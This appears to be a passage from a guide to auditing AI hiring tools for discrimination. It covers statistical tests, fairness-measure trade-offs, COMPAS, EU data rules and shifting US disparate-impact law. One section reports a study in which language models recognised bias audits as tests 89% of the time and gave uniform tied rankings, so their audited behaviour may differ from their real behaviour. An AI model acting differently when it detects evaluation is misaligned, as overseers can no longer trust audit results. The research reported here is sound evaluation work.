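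n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.32 × 0.68) / (0.40 − 0.32)² ≈ 560

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The denominator is the square of the gap, so small gaps need far more data. Detecting a drop from 40% to 36% takes about 2,300 people per group. A group with 167 applicants a month would need more than three months to reach 560, and a smaller one could take years. A large comparison group reduces the number needed in the smaller group. With the 6,000 applicants in group A as the comparison, about 280 people in the smaller group would be enough to detect the drop from 40% to 32%, but no comparison group, however large, would reduce that number much below 270.

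The same formula applies to the analyst's reading. Of the people the tool turned down, 3.3% were qualified in group A and 7.1% in group B. Detecting that difference takes about 550 files per group. If the analyst divides the 500 files read each month equally between the groups, reading enough of them will take a little over two months.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Comparing 60 groups with a common benchmark at the 5% level would give about three false alarms even if the tool were fair. The analyst can demand stronger evidence for each comparison, but this requires a larger sample. With 20 comparisons and a simple correction, the sample needed rises from 560 to about 1,070 per group. A better plan is to choose a few combinations in advance, based on complaints, earlier studies or features of the tool, and to treat any other findings as leads to check on next month's data.

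Some groups will remain too small for a useful statistical test. If 16 of 50 people in a group advance, the selection rate is 32%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 45%. The report should give that range, because writing only "no significant difference" would reassure readers even though the test had little chance of finding one. Someone should also read the 50 files, because even one may reveal a fault, such as a form that discards foreign qualifications.

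### Getting data on protected traits

Employers often don't know their applicants' ethnicity or whether they have a disability. The most reliable way to find out is to ask on a voluntary form that recruiters cannot see. Some people won't answer, perhaps because they expect the employer to use the information against them. The employer still knows whether these applicants advanced, so the analyst can check how much the missing answers matter by comparing them with the applicants who answered. If 38% of applicants who answered advanced, but only 25% of those who didn't answer, the missing answers could hide a large gap between groups.

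If applicants were not asked their ethnicity, a tester can estimate it from their names and addresses. The usual method starts with the ethnic make-up of people with the same surname in census data, then adjusts it for the applicant's neighbourhood. Suppose 30% of people with the applicant's surname belong to group B, and members of group B are three times as likely as others to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant belongs to group B rise from 3:7 to 9:7, a probability of about 56%.

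A 56% probability is a poor basis for treating someone as a member of group B, and such mistakes distort the results for the whole group. At the example employer, 40% of group A and 28% of group B advance, a gap of twelve points. If the method assigned one person in five to the wrong group, and those mistakes were unrelated to who advanced, the measured rates would be about 38% and 31%, and the measured gap would shrink to seven points.

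Mistakes in assigning applicants to groups are often connected with who advances. Members of group B who live in wealthy areas dominated by group A may be more likely both to advance and to be assigned to the wrong group, which would make the gap look larger than it is. The tester should try the method on applicants who reported their own ethnicity before relying on it for the others. Names and addresses are also of little use for identifying disability.

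A trusted third party can collect the data so that the employer never sees individual replies, which may make applicants more willing to answer. Applicants give their details to this independent body under a code number, the employer sends it the outcome for each code, and the body returns only totals for each group. It must withhold very small totals, because a report that one disabled applicant was rejected in a given month could identify that person.

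EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. The AI Act used to give specific permission to use such data to detect and correct bias only to developers of high-risk systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the developers and deployers of other AI. The change makes sense because a deployer's threshold or reviewers can cause bias that the developer cannot see. The permission already applies, well before the Act's duties for high-risk hiring systems begin.

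The permission is an exception for cases where using the data is strictly necessary. For deployers, the suspected bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. All of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits on re-use and strong security protect the data, including replacing names with codes.
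- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The rule that no other party may have access could complicate third-party testing. Having applicants send their details directly to the independent body probably fits the rule better than having the employer collect them and pass them on, but an employer should get legal advice on either arrangement. The deletion rule makes it harder to combine several months of data on a small group. Keeping monthly totals that identify nobody would solve most of that problem.

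EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of European digital rights groups, criticises the July amendment for weakening or complicating the safeguards on sensitive data. Under the wider permission, more organisations will hold such data, and Article 4a does not oblige deployers to test for bias. But an employer cannot find out how its tool treats disabled applicants without knowing who some of them are. Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so an employer with an ordinary legal basis can look for a gap affecting older women without using Article 4a.

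### Paired tests of language models

Testers can also check a language model for bias without data on real applicants. They give the model two applications that are identical except for one cue, usually the name, and compare the answers. Economists developed this method by sending fictitious applications to employers. With a language model, testers can run thousands of pairs in a day.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models this way on about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs. Each model answered yes or no to a phone screening for both candidates in 24,024 pairs. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs. It favoured the White name in 953 of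 these and the Black name in 443, a net gap of 2.1 percentage points across all pairs.

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations and suggest that developers' later training caused it. The evidence for a reversal is weak because it includes only one model from the earlier generation. There is much stronger evidence that newer models differ from each other, so an employer cannot assume that a result for one model applies to another.

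The number of pairs also matters. GPT-3.5-turbo gave matching answers in 94% of pairs, and only the remaining 6% provide evidence of bias. A tester who ran 100 pairs would find about six disagreements. Perhaps four would go in one direction and two in the other, a split that could easily be due to chance.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) examined whether the result of a bias test depends on how the tester asks. Five models received 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical triage. They rated one applicant from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applicants. None of the 36 comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the yes-or-no gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with a margin that ruled out a gap much above half a point.

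When the models ranked four applications that differed only in name, they always ranked them as tied. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties aren't evidence about race specifically. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised other rankings by varying the quality of the applications. In those rankings, the applicant listed first gained about a tenth of a place, which was comparable to or larger than any demographic effect. If an employer lists applicants alphabetically, this advantage could create an ethnic gap, because some initials are more common in some ethnic groups. Shuffling the list for each request is an easy precaution.

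They also planted gaps in the data to check that their method could find them. It found large gaps reliably but small ones less reliably. In ranking, the hiring results ruled out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study had reported, but the lending and triage results did not. A tester who finds no bias should run the same check, since a test that misses a planted gap would probably miss a real one too.

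Even a careful name test covers only a small part of how a tool could discriminate. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and other research in which identity could still be detected from the writing in résumés after identifying details were removed. Kusner and Loftus, in an article reprinted by Stoyanovich and Wood, warn that few aspects of a trait like ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so such experiments can understate discrimination. A name may also suggest social class or foreignness, which makes a gap in results hard to interpret.

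Name tests also don't cover what happens before and after the model reads the text. If the example employer's tool transcribes video answers, swapping names in the transcript will not reveal that it transcribes some accents inaccurately. The analyst could test for this by having speakers with different first languages record the same answers, then comparing the transcripts and the scores.

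## Comparing outcomes between groups

Once the outcome, the label and the groups are settled, the analyst in internal audit can run the test. The figures below show the tool's recommendations for one month, with the panel's verdict as the label. The recruiters' final decisions need the same test. If recruiters overturned half the wrongful rejections in each group and changed nothing else, the selection rate would rise from 40% to 41% in one group and from 28% to 30.6% in the other, narrowing the gap only slightly, from 12 to 10.4 percentage points.

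### The four-fifths guideline

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so here it is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. American employers usually compare this ratio with four-fifths, or 0.80, a benchmark from the employee selection guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted with other federal agencies. The agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 0.80 without advancing fewer people from group A, the example employer's tool would have to advance 32% of group B, which is 160 more people a month than now.

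Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive has brought in an unusual set of applicants. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age or disability, so if groups A and B were age groups, the employer would be using the benchmark outside the guidelines' scope.

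The agencies meant the four-fifths rule as a rough guide for deciding which employers to look at, and American courts have mostly refused to treat it as decisive. As Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, it was never the legal test for discrimination, though software developers often cite it as if it were.

The EEOC may soon drop it. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. On 16 October the EEOC sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw its interpretive guidance, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The agency planned for the rule to take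 effect in January 2027. Title VII would not change, and private plaintiffs could still sue over disparate impact. The arithmetic would also remain useful, because a large gap that an employer cannot explain can serve as evidence of intentional discrimination, according to National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026).

The ratio depends on how selective the employer is, a weakness that no change in the law would fix. Raghavan and Kim compare a process that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the guideline with a gap of half a percentage point, while the second passes with a gap of 17 points.

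The example employer could change its ratio just by moving the threshold, even with the same applicants and scores. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. If the employer raised the threshold until 10% of group A advanced, about 5.4% of group B would advance, and the ratio would fall to 0.54. If it lowered the threshold until 80% of group A advanced, the ratio would rise to 0.87. A ratio therefore means little unless the report also gives the two selection rates.

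### Size and certainty

The impact ratio measures the size of a gap but not whether chance could have produced it. For that, the analyst can use a two-proportion test, which divides the gap by the typical gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same true selection rate:

z = (0.40 − 0.28) / √(0.352 × 0.648 × (1/6,000 + 1/4,000)) ≈ 12.3

The 0.352 is the selection rate for all 10,000 applicants together, and 0.648 is the share who did not advance. A z above 1.96 or below -1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a z of 12.3 would almost never arise by chance.

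The table adds two other pools, one from a small office of the same employer and one from a much larger employer with a much smaller gap. The range is a 95% confidence interval, which contains the values of the true ratio that fit the data reasonably well.

| Pool | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio | Range for the ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example employer | 2,400 of 6,000 (40%) | 1,120 of 4,000 (28%) | 0.70 | 0.66 to 0.74 | 12.3 |
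| Small office | 24 of 60 (40%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 0.69 | 0.38 to 1.24 | 1.3 |
| Very large employer | 24,000 of 60,000 (40%) | 15,200 of 40,000 (38%) | 0.95 | 0.94 to 0.97 | 6.3 |

The small office has a slightly worse ratio than the employer as a whole, but its z of 1.3 is well within the range expected by chance. It would have passed the guideline if it had advanced two more people from group B. Its data are consistent with anything from a severe disadvantage for group B to a modest advantage.

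For a pool this small, the four-fifths guideline is nearly useless on its own. If the office's true selection rate were 36% for both groups, the ratio would fall below 0.80 by chance in roughly four months out of ten. If the true rates were 40% and 30%, a true ratio of 0.75, the office would still pass in about four months out of ten. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* pointed out both kinds of error soon after the agencies published the rule. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* later found in simulations that adding a significance test removed many of the false alarms.

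A significance test does not make a small sample more informative. The guidelines suggest looking at a longer period or at the same procedure elsewhere. If the office kept the same selection rates for three months, z would reach about 2.2. The employer as a whole uses the same tool and already shows a clear gap, which is a good reason to take the office's figures seriously. With numbers this small, the analyst should also use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly without relying on the approximation behind z.

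The very large employer has the opposite problem. It passes the guideline easily, but its gap is almost certainly not due to chance. Raghavan and Kim warn that with enough data a test will detect small quirks that may not justify legal action, and the z of 6.3 is partly due to the pool of 100,000 applicants. But the two-point gap means that 800 fewer people in group B advanced than would have at group A's rate. A significance test can't show whether that matters, which depends on what they lost and how easily the employer could have avoided it.

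The analyst should report the number of people in each group, both selection rates, the ratio with its range, and z. The ratio alone would flag the small office but not the very large employer. Using z alone would do the reverse, and would also let a firm avoid being flagged by testing its tool on too few people.

### Equal precision, unequal misses

Selection rates don't measure whether the tool picked the right people. Raghavan and Kim note that a tool that chose at random would pass any test that only compares selection rates. The analyst therefore has to compare errors between groups too, and the result depends on which errors the analyst compares.

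Precision is 95% in both groups, but the false negative rate (or miss rate) is 5% in group A and 16% in group B. A qualified person in group B is therefore more than three times as likely as one in group A to be denied an interview. This gap is also far too large to be due to chance (z ≈ 11).

The gap in selection rates comes partly from these misses and partly from the base rates. If the tool missed only 5% of qualified people in group B and kept its precision at 95%, it would advance 1,268 people, or 31.7%. The ratio would rise to 0.79, still just under four-fifths. The tool's higher miss rate in group B therefore accounts for 3.7 points of the twelve-point gap. The other 8.3 points are the difference between the panel's base rates of 40% and 31.7%. If the panel overlooks qualified people in group B, some of those 8.3 points are also due to error.

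### Why the measures conflict

Most measures of group fairness belong to one of three families:

- **Equal selection rates** means that the tool advances the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates** means that the miss rate is the same in each group, and so is the false positive rate.
- **Calibration** means that a given score corresponds to the same true probability in every group. If 70% of the people in group A with a certain score are qualified, so are 70% of the people in group B with that score. Equal precision is a related but simpler requirement that applies only to the people above the threshold.

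Each sounds like something a fair tool should satisfy, but a tool usually can't satisfy them all. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with a single equation. Let p be a group's base rate, v the precision, and h the hit rate, which is the share of qualified people whom the tool advances. Out of N applicants, pN are qualified and the tool advances hpN of them. These people make up a share v of everyone it advances, so it must also have advanced hpN × (1 − v)/v people who were not qualified. Dividing by the (1 − p)N unqualified applicants gives the false positive rate:

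false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × h

For group A, the false positive rate is (0.40/0.60) × (0.05/0.95) × 0.95 = 3.3%, which matches the 120 people wrongly advanced out of 3,600. For group B, it is (0.317/0.683) × (0.05/0.95) × 0.839 = 2.0%, or 56 out of 2,732.

If precision and hit rate are the same in both groups, the last two terms are also the same. But p/(1 − p) is larger for the group with the higher base rate, so its false positive rate must also be larger, unless precision is 100% or the hit rate is zero.

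Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is p × h plus (1 − p) times the false positive rate, where p is the share of the group that is qualified and h is the share of qualified people the tool advances. If both error rates are the same across groups but the base rates differ, the selection rates can match only if the tool advances qualified and unqualified people equally often, which would make it useless. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) studies these two measures through linear relations between them.

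Equal selection rates at every threshold also conflict with calibration when base rates differ. If each score equals the true probability of being qualified, a group's average score is its base rate. But selection rates are equal at every threshold only if the groups have the same distribution of scores, and therefore the same base rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves more generally that when base rates differ, no informative score can satisfy two of the three families exactly unless it predicts perfectly.

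For the example employer, the table shows what would happen to group B if the tool matched group A on different measures.

| | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Precision | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, for comparison | 40% | – | 95% | 5% | 3.3% |
| Group B now | 28% | 0.70 | 95% | 16% | 2.0% |
| Group B with A's precision and miss rate | 31.7% | 0.79 | 95% | 5% | 2.3% |
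| Group B with A's two error rates | 32.4% | 0.81 | 93% | 5% | 3.3% |
| Group B with A's selection rate, at best | 40% | 1.00 | 79% | 0% | 12.2% |

The last row assumes that the tool finds all 1,268 qualified people in group B. To advance 1,600, it would still have to add 332 whom the panel judged unqualified. The two rows above it differ by only about 28 people a month, so treating them as morally different would be hard to defend, even though one fails the four-fifths guideline and the other passes.

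### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. It counted scores above 4 as high risk and the rest as low risk. Among people who did not reoffend, about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had high-risk scores. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had low-risk scores. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

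Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the tool's precision was similar for Black and white defendants. Of those labelled high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend. Other researchers who rejected ProPublica's conclusion found that the scores were also calibrated.

Both sets of numbers were right. Chouldechova used ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants, in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, her equation turns Northpointe's figures into ProPublica's:

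- Black defendants: (0.51/0.49) × (0.37/0.63) × 0.72 = 44%
- White defendants: (0.39/0.61) × (0.41/0.59) × 0.52 = 23%

Any tool with similar precision for both groups would have had unequal error rates of some kind. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a threshold of 7, which is higher than the ProPublica threshold that some critics called too low. Differences in criminal history did not fully explain the imbalance. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

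The arithmetic explains the disagreement, but it doesn't show that the outcome was acceptable. If a high-risk label added a year to a sentence, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve over two and a half months more on average than white defendants. Northpointe's figures don't measure this disparity, because precision is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend, not how often people who would not have reoffended receive the label.

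To remove the gap by giving Black defendants the same false positive rate and precision as white defendants, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova suggests that in some cases it may be better to let precision differ between groups, for example by using a different threshold for each.

She also warns that the data include only offences that were discovered. In 2015, US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group than from another, the base rates of 51% and 39% are distorted, and so is every measure that relies on them.

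### Choosing a measure from the harm

Since the measures conflict, the deployer has to decide which gap between groups would do the most harm. That depends on how a mistake affects the person and how reliable the label is.

| Harm to prevent | Compare between groups | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|
| People who qualify for something go without it | Miss rate | Interviews, medical care, welfare payments |
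| People who did nothing wrong bear a burden | False positive rate | Fraud flags, detention |
| Staff read the same score as meaning different things, or wrongly as meaning the same | Calibration | Scores that a recruiter or judge sees |
| Past discrimination has distorted the label | Selection rate | Tools trained on earlier hiring decisions |

A false positive can harm a person in one setting and benefit them in another. In COMPAS, it could lead to someone losing their freedom, but in the employer's tool, it gets an unqualified person an interview. The employer should therefore give most weight to the miss rate, which is the share of qualified applicants the tool rejects. It should also check calibration, because its recruiters may see the scores.

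Selection rates are a useful check on the label because, as Raghavan and Kim point out, a biased panel or a biased hiring history cannot distort them. But comparing them flags every difference between groups as suspect, including one that reflects a real difference in who is qualified. For the employer, the ratio of 0.70 is a reason to investigate the panel as well as the tool.

The decision owner should choose the main measure, and the largest gap they will tolerate, before seeing the results. People whom the tool affects should have a say, since an employer choosing alone may prefer precision because it is the only measure on which its tool looks fair.

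Other measures remain useful after a main one has been chosen. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) argues that studies that report a single measure can hide the trade-off people most need to see. It cites 2026 hiring research in which researchers resampled data to equalise the base rates. The results then appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

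### When comparisons of error rates mislead

A gap in error rates does not prove that a tool applies a harsher standard to one group. Suppose 1,000 local and 1,000 foreign-trained applicants apply for a job, and half of each group are qualified. The tool has more information about local qualifications, so it gives 500 local applicants a 90% chance of being qualified and the other 500 a 10% chance. It has less information about the foreign-trained applicants, so it gives half of them a 60% chance and the other half a 40% chance. All these probabilities are correct. Everyone above 50% advances.

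| | Advanced | Qualified and advanced | Qualified but missed | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% | 90% |
| Foreign-trained | 500 | 300 | 200 | 40% | 60% |

The scores are calibrated, and the groups have the same base rate, selection rate and threshold. Yet the tool misses four times as many qualified people in one group. Precision also differs, so calibrated scores do not guarantee equal precision. Error rates depend on how each group's probabilities are spread around the threshold, and the foreign-trained applicants all have probabilities close to it.

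The gap reflects a real loss to foreign-trained applicants, who miss more interviews that they deserved because the tool has poorer information about them. Given that cause, a different threshold would not help much here, since lowering it to include the 40% group would advance all 1,000 foreign-trained applicants.

Of the people the example employer turned down, 3.3% in group A and 7.1% in group B were qualified. The tool may underrate group B, or a larger share of the people turned down in group B may have scored close to the threshold. The employer can investigate the cause by comparing people with the same score. If group B members who scored just below the threshold are still qualified more often than group A members who did, the score understates their chances of being qualified. Garbled transcripts could cause this. If the qualified shares are about equal at each score, the scores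 mean the same thing in both groups, and the gap reflects how the scores are distributed in each group.

The mix of applicants also affects some measures more than others. Suppose a misplaced advertisement attracts another 2,732 plainly unqualified people from group B, and the tool rejects them all. Group B's false positive rate halves to 1.0%, its selection rate falls to 17%, and the impact ratio drops to 0.42. The tool treats everyone else as before, and its precision and miss rate stay the same. Conversely, Raghavan and Kim warn that a firm can raise a group's measured selection rate by adding well-qualified members of that group to the test data. A deployer that receives a good test result should ask who was in the data.

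An employer can also pick a threshold at which the groups' selection rates happen to match, even if one group ranks far lower than the other among both the people who advance and those who don't. This would be harmless if everyone who advanced had an equal chance afterwards. But if recruiters interview from the top of the list and stop when they fill the job, people near the threshold may never get an interview. The analyst should therefore compare the groups at the point where recruiters stop.

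### How severe the conflict is in practice

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which no real tool achieves and few people demand. The amount of inequality that is unavoidable depends on the tool's accuracy. If the employer's tool had the same precision and miss rate in both groups, the false positive rates would be 3.3% and 2.3%. If COMPAS had a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 40% in both groups, the false positive rates would be about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The base rates are further apart in the COMPAS data, but most of the increase in the gap between false positive rates comes from the larger number of errors.

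So the employer cannot use Chouldechova's equation to justify missing 16% of qualified people in group B. The equation allows the tool to have the same precision and miss rate in both groups, with almost the same false positive rate. It is a much stronger justification for COMPAS's unequal error rates.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) tested how often a small tolerance removes the conflict. They considered precision, the miss rate and the false positive rate, and treated a difference of five points as a reasonable tolerance in many settings. Using five real datasets covering subjects such as school tests, loans and diabetes, they looked for a set of people that a tool could select while keeping all three measures close across groups. They found such a set for 29 of 32 combinations of outcome and group.

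A larger gap in base rates did not always make a case an exception. No solution existed for rural and urban students taking a German test, whose base rates were 27% and 9%, a gap of 18 points. But solutions existed for racial groups in data on commuting times, where the gap was nearly 21 points and the base rates were closer to 50%. Having fewer places to fill can also help, because a tool makes fewer mistakes when it picks only the people with the most certain predictions.

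*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites this work as evidence that the impossibility results often overstate practical trade-offs. That seems right for error rates, but the evidence is weaker than the count of 29 suggests. Bell and colleagues used the true outcomes in their search, so they showed that a fair selection exists, but not that anyone could find it from the information available beforehand. They describe finding such a model as an open next step. They also did not require equal selection rates, and the employer's figures show how much that measure can differ from the others.

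A tolerance of five percentage points can also allow large differences between groups. At the example employer, five points on group B's miss rate is 63 qualified people a month. If the false positive rate is around 3%, the same tolerance would accept a group with more than twice that rate. The decision owner should therefore set a separate tolerance for each measure and state it as both a percentage and a number of people.

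Even a tool that meets every tolerance could be unfair in a way that nobody tested. Smola and Smola prove that a finite checklist of measures can never certify fairness, because if the groups' data differ at all, some further measure will show a difference. This holds even when the base rates are equal. They define a violation very broadly, so that it would include a difference in how often each group mentions chess, and most such differences harm nobody. They also show that adding well-chosen measures to the checklist shrinks the largest undetected difference. A developer that calls its tool "certified fair" should be able to say which measures it tested, on which groups, at what threshold and with what tolerance.

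## Deciding what to do about a measured gap

The example employer's tool misses 16% of the qualified applicants in group B and 5% of those in group A. The right remedy depends on the cause of this gap. The employer could lower the threshold for group B, but that would not repair a transcription module that garbles some accents, and it might be illegal.

### Finding the cause

The analyst should check the data first, because mistakes there are common and easy to fix. Suppose 300 people in group B withdrew before the tool scored them, and the database recorded them as rejected. Removing them would raise group B's selection rate from 28% to 30.3%, which would explain about a fifth of the twelve-point gap.

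If the data are sound, the analyst can look for the stage that causes the gap by rerunning the tool with one thing changed at a time. For example, the analyst could have the transcripts of the 204 qualified people in group B whom the tool turned down corrected by hand. If 90 of them then advanced, and the same corrections made no difference in group A, faulty transcription would account for nearly half of those rejections.

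The developer also needs to test whether the tool's inputs contribute to the gap. For example, the tool may mark people down for career breaks, which may be more common in group B. To measure the effect, the developer has to remove career breaks from the inputs and retrain the tool, because other inputs, such as years of experience, can partly take their place.

The employer then has to check whether the tool predicts how well applicants would do the job. A tool that rewards fluent speech may suit a call centre but not a warehouse. Agreement with the panel is only weak evidence that the tool predicts performance, so the employer should also compare scores with how well the people it hired did the work. If the scores are unrelated to performance, the employer should drop the tool, even if the gap could be reduced.

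### Searching for a less discriminatory version

A less discriminatory alternative is another way of deciding that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap. Developers can often find one because many versions of a model perform almost equally well overall but make different mistakes. Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI* quotes 2023 guidance in which the EEOC made this point and said an employer might be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory version considered during development. The EEOC removed the guidance in 2025.

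Before the search starts, the decision owner chooses how to measure the gap and sets the lowest acceptable performance. The developer then builds versions with different inputs, labels, training data and thresholds, and scores the same applicants with each. The developer can discard any version that another beats on both performance and the gap. The table shows what the example employer might find.

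| Version | Qualified but missed, group A | Qualified but missed, group B | Unqualified but advanced | Wrong in total | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tool | 120 (5%) | 204 (16%) | 176 | 500 | 0.70 |
| Better transcription | 120 (5%) | 114 (9%) | 181 | 415 | 0.76 |
| Better transcription, career breaks ignored | 144 (6%) | 76 (6%) | 217 | 437 | 0.79 |
| Trained to equalise selection rates | 336 (14%) | 89 (7%) | 377 | 802 | 0.95 |

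Better transcription involves almost no trade-off. The employer would find 90 more qualified people a month and waste only five more interviews, so it would struggle to justify keeping the current tool.

Ignoring career breaks as well is harder to judge. It leads to 22 more mistakes than better transcription alone, so it is slightly less accurate, but accuracy treats a wasted interview and a missed qualified applicant as equally bad. If missing a qualified applicant is four times as bad, the weighted total is 217 + 4 × 220 = 1,097, compared with 181 + 4 × 234 = 1,117 without this change. Ignoring career breaks then gives the better result, so fairness seemed to make the results worse only because both kinds of mistake were weighted equally.

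The last version is the worst for applicants. It turns down 216 more qualified people in group A than the current tool does. But it also has the best impact ratio, so an employer that looked only at the ratio would choose it.

Differences as small as 22 mistakes may also be due to chance. If only one of the two versions is right about each of 300 applicants, chance alone typically produces a difference of about √300, or 17 mistakes. The analyst should test the leading versions on another month's applicants, especially if they were chosen from dozens, because the version that does best in a large search usually owes some of its lead to luck.

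The decision owner then has to fix, restrict or drop the tool. The employer could adopt better transcription immediately. Until the new module arrives, it could send recordings with bad audio to recruiters instead of having the tool score them. It could wait for the second month's results before making the tool ignore career breaks. The 24 extra misses in group A suggest that the panel gives weight to breaks, and the employer should find out whether breaks predict poor work or only a poor opinion from the panel. If no version meets the tolerance, or none does better than recruiters working alone, the employer should drop the tool.

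Most deployers can't retrain a model themselves, but they can change the threshold or switch off inputs. They can also require the developer by contract to disclose which versions it tried and how each performed.

### Disparate impact in US law

The legal test follows much the same order. It began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, a case about a company that required a high school diploma or passing scores on two tests for its better-paid departments. White employees were almost ten times as likely as Black employees to meet the requirements, according to Paretti (2025), in *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination*. The Supreme Court held that an employer could not use such a test without a business need for it, even if it meant no harm. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, in three steps:

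1. The person suing must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact, usually with statistics.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice relates to the job and that the business needs it.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less impact that the employer refused to adopt.

An applicant to the example employer could begin with the ratio of 0.70 and a z of 12.3. The employer would reply that the tool finds qualified people. The applicant would then point to the version with better transcription. If the employer had tested that version and rejected it to save money, it would be in a weak position.

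This gives employers a reason to look for alternatives in secret or not at all. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) suggests that employers continue analysing their workforce data under attorney-client privilege, which can keep the results out of court. But an employer can hardly rely on a test in its defence while refusing to disclose it. Not looking is also poor protection, because the applicant's expert may find the alternative during the lawsuit.

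### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact wherever they lawfully could. The order rests on the view that the doctrine presumes discrimination from any difference in outcomes and pushes employers towards racial balancing.

The EEOC told its offices to close nearly all charges based only on disparate impact by 30 September 2025. Workers whose charges it closed received letters allowing them to sue on their own. In June 2026 the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that puts intentional discrimination first. Within days, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the 1978 selection guidelines are unconstitutional. The opinion would also make the second step much easier for employers, who would only have to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful for serving a valid business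 purpose", according to National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). Almost any screening tool would meet that standard. But the opinion binds only the EEOC, as National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact?* (2026) reports, and courts may reject it.

Other agencies have made similar changes. The Labor Department withdrew its version of the selection guidelines, which applied to federal contractors, effective 26 October 2026. The Federal Trade Commission ended its own disparate impact enforcement in August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

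The EEOC also wants to stop collecting some of the data that reveal gaps. On 9 November it sent the White House a final rule to abolish the EEO-1, an annual report in which larger employers count their staff by job category, race and sex. Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) cites the agency's estimate that the report costs about 110,000 filers $273 million a year, or roughly $2,500 each. The EEO-1 covers staff, so it never showed whom a screening tool rejected. A separate plan to end the record-keeping rules in the selection guidelines could matter more, because those rules require data on applicants. According to National Law Review, the EEOC had not yet opened that plan for comment in October.

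In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act on 21 July 2026. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains the CFPB's reasoning that a ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex does not cover effects alone. A lender still breaks the rule if it deliberately uses a neutral criterion as a proxy for a protected trait.

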